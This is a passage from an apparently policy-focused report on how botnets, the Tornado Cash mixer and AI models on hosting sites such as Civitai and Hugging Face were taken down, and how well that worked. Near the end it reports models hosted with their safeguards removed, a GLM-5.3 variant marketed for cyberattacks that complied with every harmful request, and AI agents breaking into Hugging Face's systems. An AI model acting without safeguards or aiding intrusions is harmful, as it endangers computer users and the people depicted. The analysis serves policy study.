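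Peer-to-peer design can't be the whole reason Sality lasted so long, though Kapko (2026) credits it in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. GameOver Zeus was also peer-to-peer and lasted less than three years. Police had much less reason to spend years on Sality, because criminals used GameOver Zeus to steal more than $100 million, whereas CrowdStrike could attribute only about $150,000 in stolen cryptocurrency to Sality. By the time police acted, Sality had shrunk by more than 98% from its reported peak, presumably as people replaced or cleaned their computers.

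Most of the recent botnet operations have been part of Operation Endgame, a series of joint actions that began in 2024. They target the programs that criminals use to get into computers before stealing data or demanding a ransom. In June 2026, police acted against three of these programs, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. According to Baba Aissa's *Opération Endgame* (2026), police took hundreds of servers offline, recovered 27 million stolen logins and froze €41 million in cryptocurrency. They also cleaned 15,000 websites that SocGholish had infected, according to Palmer's *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (2026).

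Police announced the next round on November 12, less than five months later. It targeted StealC again and also hit Gootloader and CastleRAT. Nine countries took part, and Zorz (2026) reports 235 seized servers in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*. Gootloader's operators had broken into ordinary websites and pushed them up the search results to attract victims. The Dutch police say in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026) that the partners cleaned 681 of these sites and seized 218 domain names.

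### What removal depended on

| Botnet | Machines | Countries acting | Result | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | 12 | Nearly all cut off; infections down 31% in six weeks | A new version after about six weeks, without peer-to-peer links |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million over nine and a half months | 8 | Cut off in January, deleted in April | A new botnet after almost ten months |
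| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000 | 7 | Police sent an uninstaller | A small campaign after about four months; other methods until at least January 2025 |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | 10 in the joint campaign | Deleted from about 4,258 American machines and networks; command sent to 5,539 addresses | Copies remained in other countries and on USB drives |
| Sality, 2026 | More than 15,000 | 4 | Cut off, not deleted | Operator still free |

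Police could delete Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX in bulk because the malware was built to accept remote updates or commands, and police had captured the servers that sent them. With GameOver Zeus and Sality, they only cut the infected machines off from their operators. That stopped most of the harm, because operators have little use for a botnet they can't command.

All five operations also relied on the owners of the infected computers not wanting the malware. The owners had no reason to fight its deletion in court or to reinstall it. The comebacks were the work of the operators, who in most cases were still free and could write or spread new malware.

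### A model on hijacked servers and a model on its owner's computer

Suppose a gang breaks into the servers of fifty companies and secretly runs an AI model on them to write fraudulent messages. The companies are victims, like the owners of computers infected with Emotet, and would delete the model once they learned about it. A judge willing to authorise the deletion of PlugX would probably see little difference between the two cases. The gang also has to send the model its tasks and collect the results, which gives police a command structure to capture.

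Police could delete all fifty copies at once only if the gang had set up a way to update or remove them remotely. Otherwise, police would have to find each company and ask it to clean its servers. Either way, the gang would still have the weights and could break into other servers and start again, much as Emotet's operators did. If the model ran without anyone directing it, police would have no operator's server to capture, and emergency measures would depend on the companies and on control of the hardware.

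Almost none of this applies to a person who downloads an open-weight model on purpose. Cutting off communication was enough to disable GameOver Zeus, but it would not disable the model, which works without contacting its developer. The program that runs the model may update itself, and its maker could use an update to block a particular model. But users could keep the old version or switch to another program. Similarly, eMule users were unaffected when the company behind eDonkey agreed to disable its own software.

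The legal argument for deleting a model is also weaker. The PlugX warrants covered software that hackers had put on other people's computers. Someone who lawfully downloaded a model hasn't been hacked, and could both challenge the deletion in court and restore the file from a backup.

A government could instead ask people to delete their copies, and the GameOver Zeus cleanup is a partial guide to how many would comply. Its victims had good reason to remove a program that stole their banking passwords, and the American government pointed them to removal tools, yet infections fell by only 31% in six weeks. Many of those victims probably never heard the warning. People who downloaded a model know they have it, so companies with lawyers might comply quickly. Fraudsters would ignore the request. If the government then banned possession, police would have to identify the remaining owners and search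 their computers one at a time.

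## Sanctions on Tornado Cash, 2022 to 2026

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) forbade Americans to use Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run as written, and its developers had given up the power to change the ones that hold users' money. Police disabled botnets by taking over the channels criminals used to send commands, but Tornado Cash doesn't need commands from anyone. OFAC couldn't delete the programs, so the sanctions could work only if people and companies stopped dealing with them.

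### How the mixer works

Most of the money in Tornado Cash is on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger shows every payment between numbered accounts, called addresses. If a company pays an employee in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, the company can look up everything the employee later does with that address. Tornado Cash lets people move money to a new address without a visible link to the old one. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how. Suppose an employee called Mia wants to move 1 ETH.

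1. Mia sends exactly 1 ETH to a pool that accepts only that amount. Other pools take 0.1, 10 or 100 ETH. Everyone in a pool pays in the same sum, so nobody can match a withdrawal to a deposit by its size.
2. Before paying, Mia's computer picks a long random number, which stays secret, and computes a hash from it. Cryptographers call this hash a commitment. Mia sends it along with the money, and the contract adds it to a public list of all deposits.
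3. To get the money out, Mia's computer uses the secret number to produce a zero-knowledge proof. This piece of data proves to the contract that Mia knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to a new address that Mia has chosen. It also stores a code derived from the secret, so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.
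5. The new address has no ETH to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and topping it up from the old address would reveal the link. Mia can therefore send the proof to a relayer, who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps a small part of the money, for example 0.02 ETH. The relayer never learns which deposit was Mia's.

The mixer's privacy comes from its other users. If Mia's deposit is the only one in the pool, anyone can tell whose money comes out. With 1,000 deposits from 1,000 people, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing right, or better if Mia withdraws within minutes or reuses an old address. Sanctions that scare away some users therefore make the mixer less useful to everyone who stays.

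At first the developers could alter the contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that ability. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that about 7,500 computers called nodes keep copies of Ethereum's ledger, which includes its contracts. Removing Tornado Cash would have required changing Ethereum itself.

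Holders of a token called TORN could still vote to change some parts around the pools. In May 2023 an attacker gained control of the voting, and TORN's price fell 40% before the attacker gave control back. Even with every vote, the attacker could not have taken the ether in the pools, because voting did not control those contracts.

### The parts that pressure could reach

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash a few months after thieves stole $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, which moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, and sent hundreds of millions of it through the mixer. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That figure appears to be roughly the total that had passed through it, including lawful money. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate by Nadler and Schär that about 70% of the volume before the sanctions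 was not illicit. *zkMixer* (2025) gives a compatible figure, with more than 25% of deposits linked to illicit activity.

The sanctions barred Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with the contracts. Most foreigners could legally continue, so use would not have fallen to zero even if every American had obeyed. But convenient use of the mixer depended on companies and people within reach of the law.

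| Part | Who could act | What happened | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Its operators and hosting firms | The main sites went offline | Copies, because the site's code was public |
| Code repository | GitHub, where the developers kept the code | It removed the code and suspended developers' accounts, then restored the code in September 2022 | Copies on other sites |
| Stablecoins in the pools | Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC | It froze about $75,000 | Ether, which has no issuer |
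| Node providers | Infura and Alchemy, which connect many wallets to Ethereum | They stopped forwarding requests to the contracts | Other providers, or a user's own node |
| Relayers | Their operators | OFAC put the relayer service on the sanctions list | Foreign relayers, or withdrawing without one |
| Exchanges | The companies that run them | Some blocked transactions with the mixer | Moving the money through other addresses first |
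| Block builders | The firms that choose which transactions go into the ledger | Many left out the mixer's transactions | Builders that kept including them |
| Developers | Dutch and American police | They arrested two of the three founders | The contracts |

Only stablecoin issuers could freeze money inside the pools. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to exchange for a dollar, and the company can freeze the tokens at any address. Issuers do this often, mostly without waiting for OFAC. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) finds that issuers have frozen about $1.4 billion of the stablecoin USDT and $108 million of USDC, and that over 94% of the freezes had no public American sanctions listing behind them. Some addresses held little or nothing when they were frozen, possibly because their owners had already moved the money. But Tornado Cash users mostly deposited ether,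 so Circle, which issues USDC, could freeze only a tiny part of the total.

The loss of the website probably mattered more to ordinary users. It had reduced the five steps to a few clicks, and without it they had to find a trustworthy copy or run the software themselves. Brownworth and colleagues think the loss of the websites and the blocks at exchanges may explain much of the drop in use. All this happened within weeks, so the data can't separate people who feared prosecution from people who found the mixer too much trouble.

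### How far use fell

Every study found a steep fall, but their estimates of its size differ, mostly because the researchers counted different things and compared them with different earlier periods.

| Who counted | What they counted | Coverage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals | Ethereum, January 2020 to December 2023 | Down 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, to June 2025 | Down over 90% within a month |
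| Chainalysis | Value of money coming in | First 30 days | Down 68% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions on the original version | Ethereum, to 2025 | Down 97% |

The New York Fed's 72% is the drop from the average for the whole period before the sanctions to the average afterwards. Weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro and colleagues report much higher averages before the sanctions, with more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week on Ethereum.

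Those numbers are probably peaks. They can't be averages, because at 3,800 deposits a week users would have made more than 500,000 between January 2020 and August 2022, and the study's table lists only about 202,000 from the launch until June 2025. The New York Fed's later average of about 650 transactions a week is a fall of 89% from 6,000, which almost closes the gap between the two studies.

Measuring from a peak also overstates the sanctions' effect. Wu and Bear report that use of mixers peaked in April 2022, four months before the sanctions, so some of the fall probably came before them. They don't say which earlier level they used for their 97% figure. The 72% is the safest of these figures for the lasting effect on Ethereum, although it could understate the immediate effect, because the earlier average includes months when few people had heard of the mixer.

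Use also fell on the two other blockchains that Cristodaro and colleagues studied. On BNB Smart Chain, activity in the smaller pools held up for several weeks before declining. The pools for the largest sums generally lost users fastest, perhaps because rich users had more to lose or because a large deposit needs more deposits alongside it to stay anonymous.

Some of the lost activity moved to other mixers. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that people left Tornado Cash in a panic when OFAC announced the sanctions, and that people began using a second mixer that had been almost idle in June and July. In a larger shift, Railgun, a competing privacy service, grew from 13% of Ethereum mixer transactions in 2022 to about 70% in 2025, when Tornado Cash had 25%.

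Since May 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against lists of stolen or sanctioned money and rejected any that match. Its users can later prove to an exchange that their money passed the check, without revealing their other transactions. Privacy Pools, which opened in March 2025, accepts every deposit but requires users to show when they withdraw that their money came from a screened group. Both depend on companies to update the lists, and these companies could make mistakes or exclude lawful users. But they gave honest people a lower-risk alternative to Tornado Cash, much as Spotify gave people who downloaded music illegally a lower-risk way to listen.

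Wu and Bear found that transactions across all the privacy services on Ethereum's main network fell by 48% on average during the sanctions. That overstates the drop in mixer use, because many users moved to cheaper networks connected to Ethereum. By 2025 these networks carried nearly half of all mixer activity, up from almost none before the sanctions. Total mixer activity may by then have been about as high as before the sanctions.

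### Money left in the pools

The amount of money in the mixer recovered much better than the number of transactions. The two can move in opposite directions. A week with 1,200 deposits and 1,200 withdrawals leaves the pool the same size, while a week with 300 deposits and 250 withdrawals has far fewer transactions but increases the pool.

Brownworth and colleagues found that the average balance was higher after the sanctions than before in the 0.1, 1 and 10 ETH pools, but about 4,300 ETH lower in the 100 ETH pool. Because the 100 ETH pool held most of the money, the average combined balance of the four pools fell by about 2,000 ETH. The earlier averages were also fairly easy to exceed because they included the first months of 2020, when the pools were nearly empty. But the balances rose again after a wave of withdrawals in August 2022, and by late 2023 they were close to or above their old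 peaks.

The evidence favours a recovery in the Ethereum pools' balances over the steady decline that Cristodaro and colleagues describe. They report that the pools had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months, and continued to shrink after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits for each pool in their own table leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly a quarter below 200,000. Wu and Bear also found that people kept depositing more than they withdrew.

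Balances have grown further since then. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that four pools held about $444 million in early December 2026. At that day's price, this was roughly 300,000 ETH, twice the June 2025 amount. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound in the three months after the sanctions ended, but a large amount of money arrived later. In dollars, the total was almost the same as the $445 million that Wu and Bear report for July 2022.

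A full pool doesn't guarantee good privacy, because one person can make hundreds of deposits. Someone hiding among 1,000 deposits is much easier to find if they came from ten people than if they came from 1,000. According to the New York Fed study, the number of new depositing addresses fell from about 297 a week before the sanctions to about 70 a week afterwards. The sanctions therefore weakened the privacy Tornado Cash offered, even though its contracts still worked.

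### The builders who choose what goes into the ledger

A withdrawal from Tornado Cash takes effect only when someone adds it to Ethereum's ledger, and few people could do that. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks one participant, the proposer, to add a block of new transactions. Since late 2022, most proposers have gotten their blocks from specialists called builders, who collect waiting transactions and arrange them to earn as much as possible. The builders send their blocks to an intermediary, which tells the proposer who built each block and how much its builder will pay, but not what is in it. The proposer generally takes the highest offer.

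Twelve builders produced about 79% of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues studied. If all twelve had refused Tornado Cash transactions, users would have had to rely on small builders and on proposers who still made their own blocks. During the first year, however, several large builders included the transactions, and a growing share of blocks contained at least one.

On August 17, 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that OFAC could sanction smart contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Two other builders, Titan and Faith, then produced over half of the blocks that contained these transactions. Faith was active only briefly, and Titan handled nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders processed.

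The total barely changed, because Titan included the transactions the others left out. The study's estimates imply that the mixer appeared in about 1.4% of blocks just before the ruling and 1.2% just after, a drop that could easily be chance. Without Titan and Faith, the share would have fallen by about two thirds.

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the ruling persuaded builders to comply by making the law clearer. This is plausible, but the study can't separate the ruling's effect from that of the criminal charges American prosecutors brought against two of the mixer's founders the same month, on August 23. Builders might well have worried more about a criminal case than about a ruling in a civil one.

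The researchers also call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile, since it depended on one company, Titan. But losing Titan would have slowed the mixer more than disabled it. Titan built roughly one block in ten, so a user whose transaction only Titan would accept waited about two minutes on average. If Titan had also refused and the remaining willing builders made one block in a hundred, the average wait would have been 20 minutes, which is tolerable for someone who plans to leave money in a pool for weeks. Stopping the transactions completely would have required nearly every builder to refuse. Banks were a good target in the spam trade because sellers couldn't easily find another willing bank, whereas a single willing builder could serve every user of the mixer.

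Proposers could also decline blocks from builders known to include Tornado Cash transactions, and some did throughout the period. But the two largest, which together proposed 40% of blocks, regularly accepted blocks with these transactions. Nodes could have rejected those blocks afterwards, which would have split the ledger in two, but none tried.

Blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than others, so money doesn't explain why builders and proposers kept including them. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical. Some participants may instead have done nothing because filtering takes a decision and some effort. Others may have believed that the sanctions didn't apply to them, since OFAC had given little guidance about who had to filter.

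### Who stayed

Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities fell from about 14% before the sanctions to less than 3% afterwards. The share whose money came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%. Many more of the remaining users also deposited within a day of creating their address, which is what someone trying to avoid identification might do.

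These figures suggest that cautious, law-abiding people left and riskier users stayed, but they may exaggerate the change, because an address without a label may well belong to an honest person. Exchanges had begun blocking transactions with the mixer, so a customer who still wanted privacy had a good reason to move the money to a personal address first, and would then appear in the data as having an unknown source of funds. People also used intermediate addresses when they withdrew money. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* finds that after the sanctions more than 85% of withdrawn ether went on to such addresses instead of directly to exchanges or trading services.

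There is more direct evidence that thieves kept using the mixer. Wu and Bear cite *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (2025), which found that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum between the start of the sanctions and mid-2025. By this measure, the sanctions failed to deny criminals the service.

The 78% is a share of attacks, not of the mixer's users or money, and it doesn't measure the number of attacks. Without the same figure for the years before 2022, it also can't show whether attackers came to rely on the mixer more or less. Comparing it with the estimate that 70% of the earlier volume was lawful doesn't show that the mixer went from mostly lawful to mostly criminal use.

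Wu and Bear also write that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by 2025 and were moving money between blockchains and through exchanges that no company runs. This is consistent with the 78% figure if a few thieves with enormous sums left and many with smaller sums stayed. In a mixer with few other customers, $100 million is harder to hide than $100,000, so the loss of customers may have inconvenienced the biggest criminals more than the typical one.

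Lawful users had more reason than criminals to obey the OFAC sanctions, and by 2023 they could use Railgun instead. Thieves already risked prison, so violating sanctions added little to their risk. Total use of Tornado Cash therefore probably fell much more than criminal use, and withdrawing an AI model would likely have the same effect.

### Van Loon and the end of the sanctions

Six Ethereum users, including Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions began. They lost in Texas in August 2023, before the builders changed course, but won on appeal. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers.

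The case depended on whether Tornado Cash's immutable contracts were property, because American sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. *zkMixer* quotes the judges' holding that the contracts "are not the 'property' of a foreign national or entity". An owner can keep other people out, but not even the developers could stop anyone, including North Korea's hackers, from using these contracts. The judges acknowledged that criminals were abusing the mixer but left it to Congress to update a law written long before blockchains existed.

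The Fifth Circuit's ruling covered only contracts that nobody can change, and it left OFAC free to sanction people, companies and services they control. Troutman's law-firm podcast *Unpacking the Fifth Circuit's Landmark Tornado Cash Decision* pointed out that the government could still appeal. Instead, the U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The next month, the trial court barred OFAC from enforcing the original listing.

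The developers' decision in 2020 thus protected the contracts from both deletion and sanctions. Publishing an AI model's weights doesn't provide the same protection. Ethereum's nodes run every contract as part of keeping the ledger, so Tornado Cash needed no computer of its own. A downloaded model runs only on a machine whose owner chooses to run it, and that machine is clearly property.

### Pertsev, Storm and the services around the contracts

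Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders, in Amsterdam two days after OFAC announced the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev had argued that the mixer ran by itself and that its developers couldn't control what people did with it. The judges answered that the founders had designed it to work that way and had not built in any real safeguards against crime. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the courts released him under electronic monitoring so he could prepare his case.

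In August 2023, American prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to run a money-transmitting business without a licence. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that the licensing charge rests on the theory that Tornado Cash conspired with its relayers. This shifted attention from the immutable contracts to the relayers, who handled withdrawals for a fee.

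In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but failed to agree on the other two charges. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges and suggested October. The court has since scheduled the retrial for April 2027 but has not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. Semenov has not stood trial.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' music piracy. Within days, Storm's lawyers wrote to the judge to use the decision in Storm's defense. Prosecutors replied on April 7 that it was irrelevant, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). They said that Cox had discouraged infringement and had a system that dealt with 98% of it, whereas Storm had considered practical safeguards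 and decided against them. They also said that Storm had told theft victims the team could do little, while the team made over 250 changes to the mixer's infrastructure.

The Cox decision interpreted copyright law in a civil case, so it doesn't bind a judge in a criminal trial about money laundering. Its central distinction between knowing about customers' wrongdoing and intending it could still help Storm on the laundering and sanctions charges. It is less useful against his conviction, because running an unlicensed money transmitter can be a crime even if every customer is honest.

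The 250 changes could matter for the same reason. A developer who publishes an immutable program and then stops working on it has a much better defence than one who keeps running the website and improving the relayer system. The judges in the Napster case also limited the company's duties to what it could control. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, made a similar distinction in August 2025. The Block reports that he did not consider programming itself an offence but promised further prosecutions of people who knowingly help criminals.

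The prosecutions did not stop Tornado Cash. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who supports Storm, said in January 2026 that Storm's software was still usable years after Storm had stopped working on it. American authorities did shut down Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer that needed a server run by its founders, when they arrested the founders in April 2024. Both founders pleaded guilty and were sentenced to prison, one for five years and the other for four.

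### A weakness that nobody can repair

In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development and had no wish to punish Tornado Cash users, urged them to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). The foundation said that today's computers could attack BN254, the elliptic curve behind the mixer's proofs. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not at risk.

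The contracts pay anyone who presents a valid proof, so an attacker who learned to forge proofs could take other people's deposits without knowing their secret numbers. The developers of an ordinary service would replace the weak cryptography, but nobody can alter these contracts. Programmers can only publish new ones and hope that users move their money. Users who have lost their secret numbers can't withdraw, so their money will stay in the old pools, where such an attacker could take it.

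## AI models removed from hosting sites, 2023 to 2026

A company that hosts an AI model can delete its own copy in seconds, whereas nobody can delete the Tornado Cash contracts. Hosts have removed models after complaints from developers, copyright groups, payment companies and journalists.

### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. The smallest model had 7 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, about as much as a few high-definition films. The largest had 65 billion and took up 130 gigabytes. Anyone with a fast connection and enough disk space could download all four models within a day or so.

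Meta sent removal requests to websites that offered copies of the weights or helped people get them. After a copyright complaint from Meta, GitHub took down a project that contained only a script for downloading the weights. Such requests could work on companies, which have legal departments and something to lose, but not on people sharing the files with one another. Lawyers disagreed about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them rather than a person writing them.

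Meta changed course on July 18, 2023, four and a half months after LLaMA leaked. It published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and let most companies use it commercially. Few people then had a reason to look for the leaked files, because a better model was free and legal. The case shows how quickly a developer can follow a leaked model with a published one, but it is poor evidence of what a long removal campaign could achieve, because Meta released the successor so soon.

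### Two Dutch language models

BREIN, the anti-piracy group that got Dutch internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, has also targeted AI models over their training data. In late January 2025 it got GEITje-7B, a Dutch language model, taken offline. According to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*, the model's training data included tens of thousands of Dutch books from Library Genesis, a pirate library that Dutch providers already block at BREIN's request.

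The second removal followed within two weeks. BREIN asked the creator of another model, used mostly as a chatbot, what data it was trained on, where the data came from and whether the creator had a licence for it. BREIN threatened to sue if the creator did not answer, and the creator withdrew the model without further discussion.

BREIN succeeded quickly because the people it was dealing with were identifiable, had published their work openly, and had little to gain from an expensive court case. No court ruled on whether training a model on pirated books makes the model itself unlawful, so a company with more money might have refused to remove its model.

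Some copies probably remained, because GEITje had been available since December 2023 and anyone could download the second model too. Piracy Monitor mentions no attempt to trace those copies. This may not have mattered much to BREIN, because it mainly objected to the creators distributing something made from stolen books, and they stopped.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The largest known removal took place at Civitai, a site that opened in late 2022 for sharing image-generating models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes an easy web interface that showed large sample images for each model and let users rate and comment on models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

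Most files on Civitai are adapters, small add-ons that change what a complete image model produces. An adapter might make the model draw in a certain style or reproduce one person's face. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025. About 15% of them, or 33,804, were labeled as imitating a real person. The researchers could identify 8,243 of these people, most often actors.

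Some targets were little known, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) mentions one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The paper also reports that users uploaded almost 2,400 new deepfake models in December 2024 alone. Ghosh and colleagues cite the same research for totals since 2022 of nearly 35,000 models, 96% of them depicting women, and close to 15 million downloads.

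Civitai had rules against explicit images of real people, but it couldn't control what anyone did with an adapter after downloading it. In August 2024 it also banned "bounties" for depictions of real people. A bounty was a user's offer to pay others for making a model or an image. Banned bounties, both explicit and non-explicit, were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote up their study in January 2026, though some may have been old requests that Civitai never deleted.

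In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site had come under pressure from payment processors and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai sells a virtual currency that users spend on the site, so it needs payment processors. Journalists had been reporting on abusive uses of the site since 2023, but it had not banned these models. Pressure from the payment processors probably caused the ban, but the new laws came at about the same time and might have led Civitai to a similar decision anyway.

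Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the new policy, well above the 33,804 that Wagner and Cetinic counted in January. If users kept adding about 2,400 a month until May, the total would have reached about 43,000. The other 7,000 or more deleted models may have lacked the label.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Some Civitai users had begun saving models earlier in May, when the site first signalled stricter rules. Civitai then gave uploaders a short warning before it deleted anything, which gave these users more time to make copies. They organised the work on the chat service Discord and put the copies on Hugging Face. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported more than 5,000 of the deleted models there.

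The uploaders had given the files generic names such as "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists built an index on a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new copy. 404 Media found the copies by checking that index against a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had kept.

About 10% of the deleted models had therefore resurfaced, based on minimums of 5,000 copies and 50,000 deletions. The real share was probably higher, because 404 Media counted copies on only one site, less than two months after the ban, when archivists were still uploading more. The count also left out copies on people's own disks. The share would be lower if Civitai deleted more than 50,000 models. With 70,000 deletions, for example, 5,000 copies would be 7%. But the count of copies is probably too low by a much larger factor than the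 count of deletions.

Many copies of the deleted models could be on private disks. Fifteen million downloads of 35,000 models come to about 430 per model. Even if nine in ten downloads were repeats or automated, an average of more than 40 people would have had each model before Civitai deleted it. The most popular models had far more than 40 owners, though the least popular may have had none besides their uploaders.

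The list of deleted models included each file's hash, so Hugging Face could have used the hashes to find exact copies automatically, even if they had been renamed. That would probably have caught most of the archivists' uploads, since the archivists were trying to preserve the originals.

Hugging Face instead relied largely on complaints. Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the models were still up more than a week after the 404 Media report. Its reporters found that a few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection. They sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models they had reviewed, and the company removed some of them. It did not ban the accounts, which still offered many similar models. Closing these accounts would have removed thousands of files at once, though their owners could have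 opened new ones.

### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves up

The company's content policy bans sexual content "created without explicit consent". It is less clear whether the ban covers an adapter, which contains no images and produces sexual ones only if a user asks. Wagner and Cetinic read the policy as restricting models that imitate real people without their consent, whereas 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids such models. Transformer had a stronger case, because the names or descriptions of the models it reviewed made their sexual purpose obvious.

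The problem persisted a year later. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on the site. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. The watchdog also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

Hugging Face has a similar difficulty with language models that could help hackers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, the month AI agents broke into the company's own systems, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. That was roughly 0.2% of everything on the site. The content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for either.

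In early October, Hugging Face took down one of these models, a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, under a name that didn't mention attacks. If Hugging Face was judging models by how their makers promoted them, its test was much like the Supreme Court's in the Grokster case, and an uploader could pass it by choosing a blander name. But the company didn't apply this test consistently. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site openly marketed for cyberattacks, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only the one.

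The danger from such models is real but hard to measure. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known web browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. It also found that, after researchers removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Browser makers usually fix known weaknesses quickly, so the browser attacks would mostly threaten people who hadn't installed the updates.

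People who work on these models disagree about whether Hugging Face should host them. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and that its users don't necessarily mean harm. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considered that different from offering the finished product to everyone. Whether taking the models down is worth the inconvenience to honest users depends on how many attackers couldn't remove the safeguards themselves. Nobody quoted in the article gives a number.

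### A dominant host with a new owner

Hugging Face's decisions matter because so many people depend on it. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of the site's download records, describes it as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models. Its exact share of distribution is hard to establish because its records don't include downloads from rival sites or copies people share privately. Still, removing a model from Hugging Face takes it away from where most people would look first.

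Downloads from the site are also very concentrated. The analysis selected the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. Many models stayed popular for a long time, so the selection included only 2,875 of about 1.9 million models. These accounted for half of all downloads. A small team could review that many by hand. It would still miss most abusive models, which tend to have few users, but it could find a dangerous one before it became widely used.

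In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. He promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

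The purchase would put the main host for open models and the leading designer of the chips that run them under one owner. The effect on removals is uncertain. Nvidia has little commercial reason to be strict, because it sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Huang recently co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. But Nvidia needs the American government's permission to export many of its chips, which could make official requests harder to refuse. Governments have also proposed legal duties for hosts, which would leave less to the owner's discretion.

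### What users lose with the index and the host

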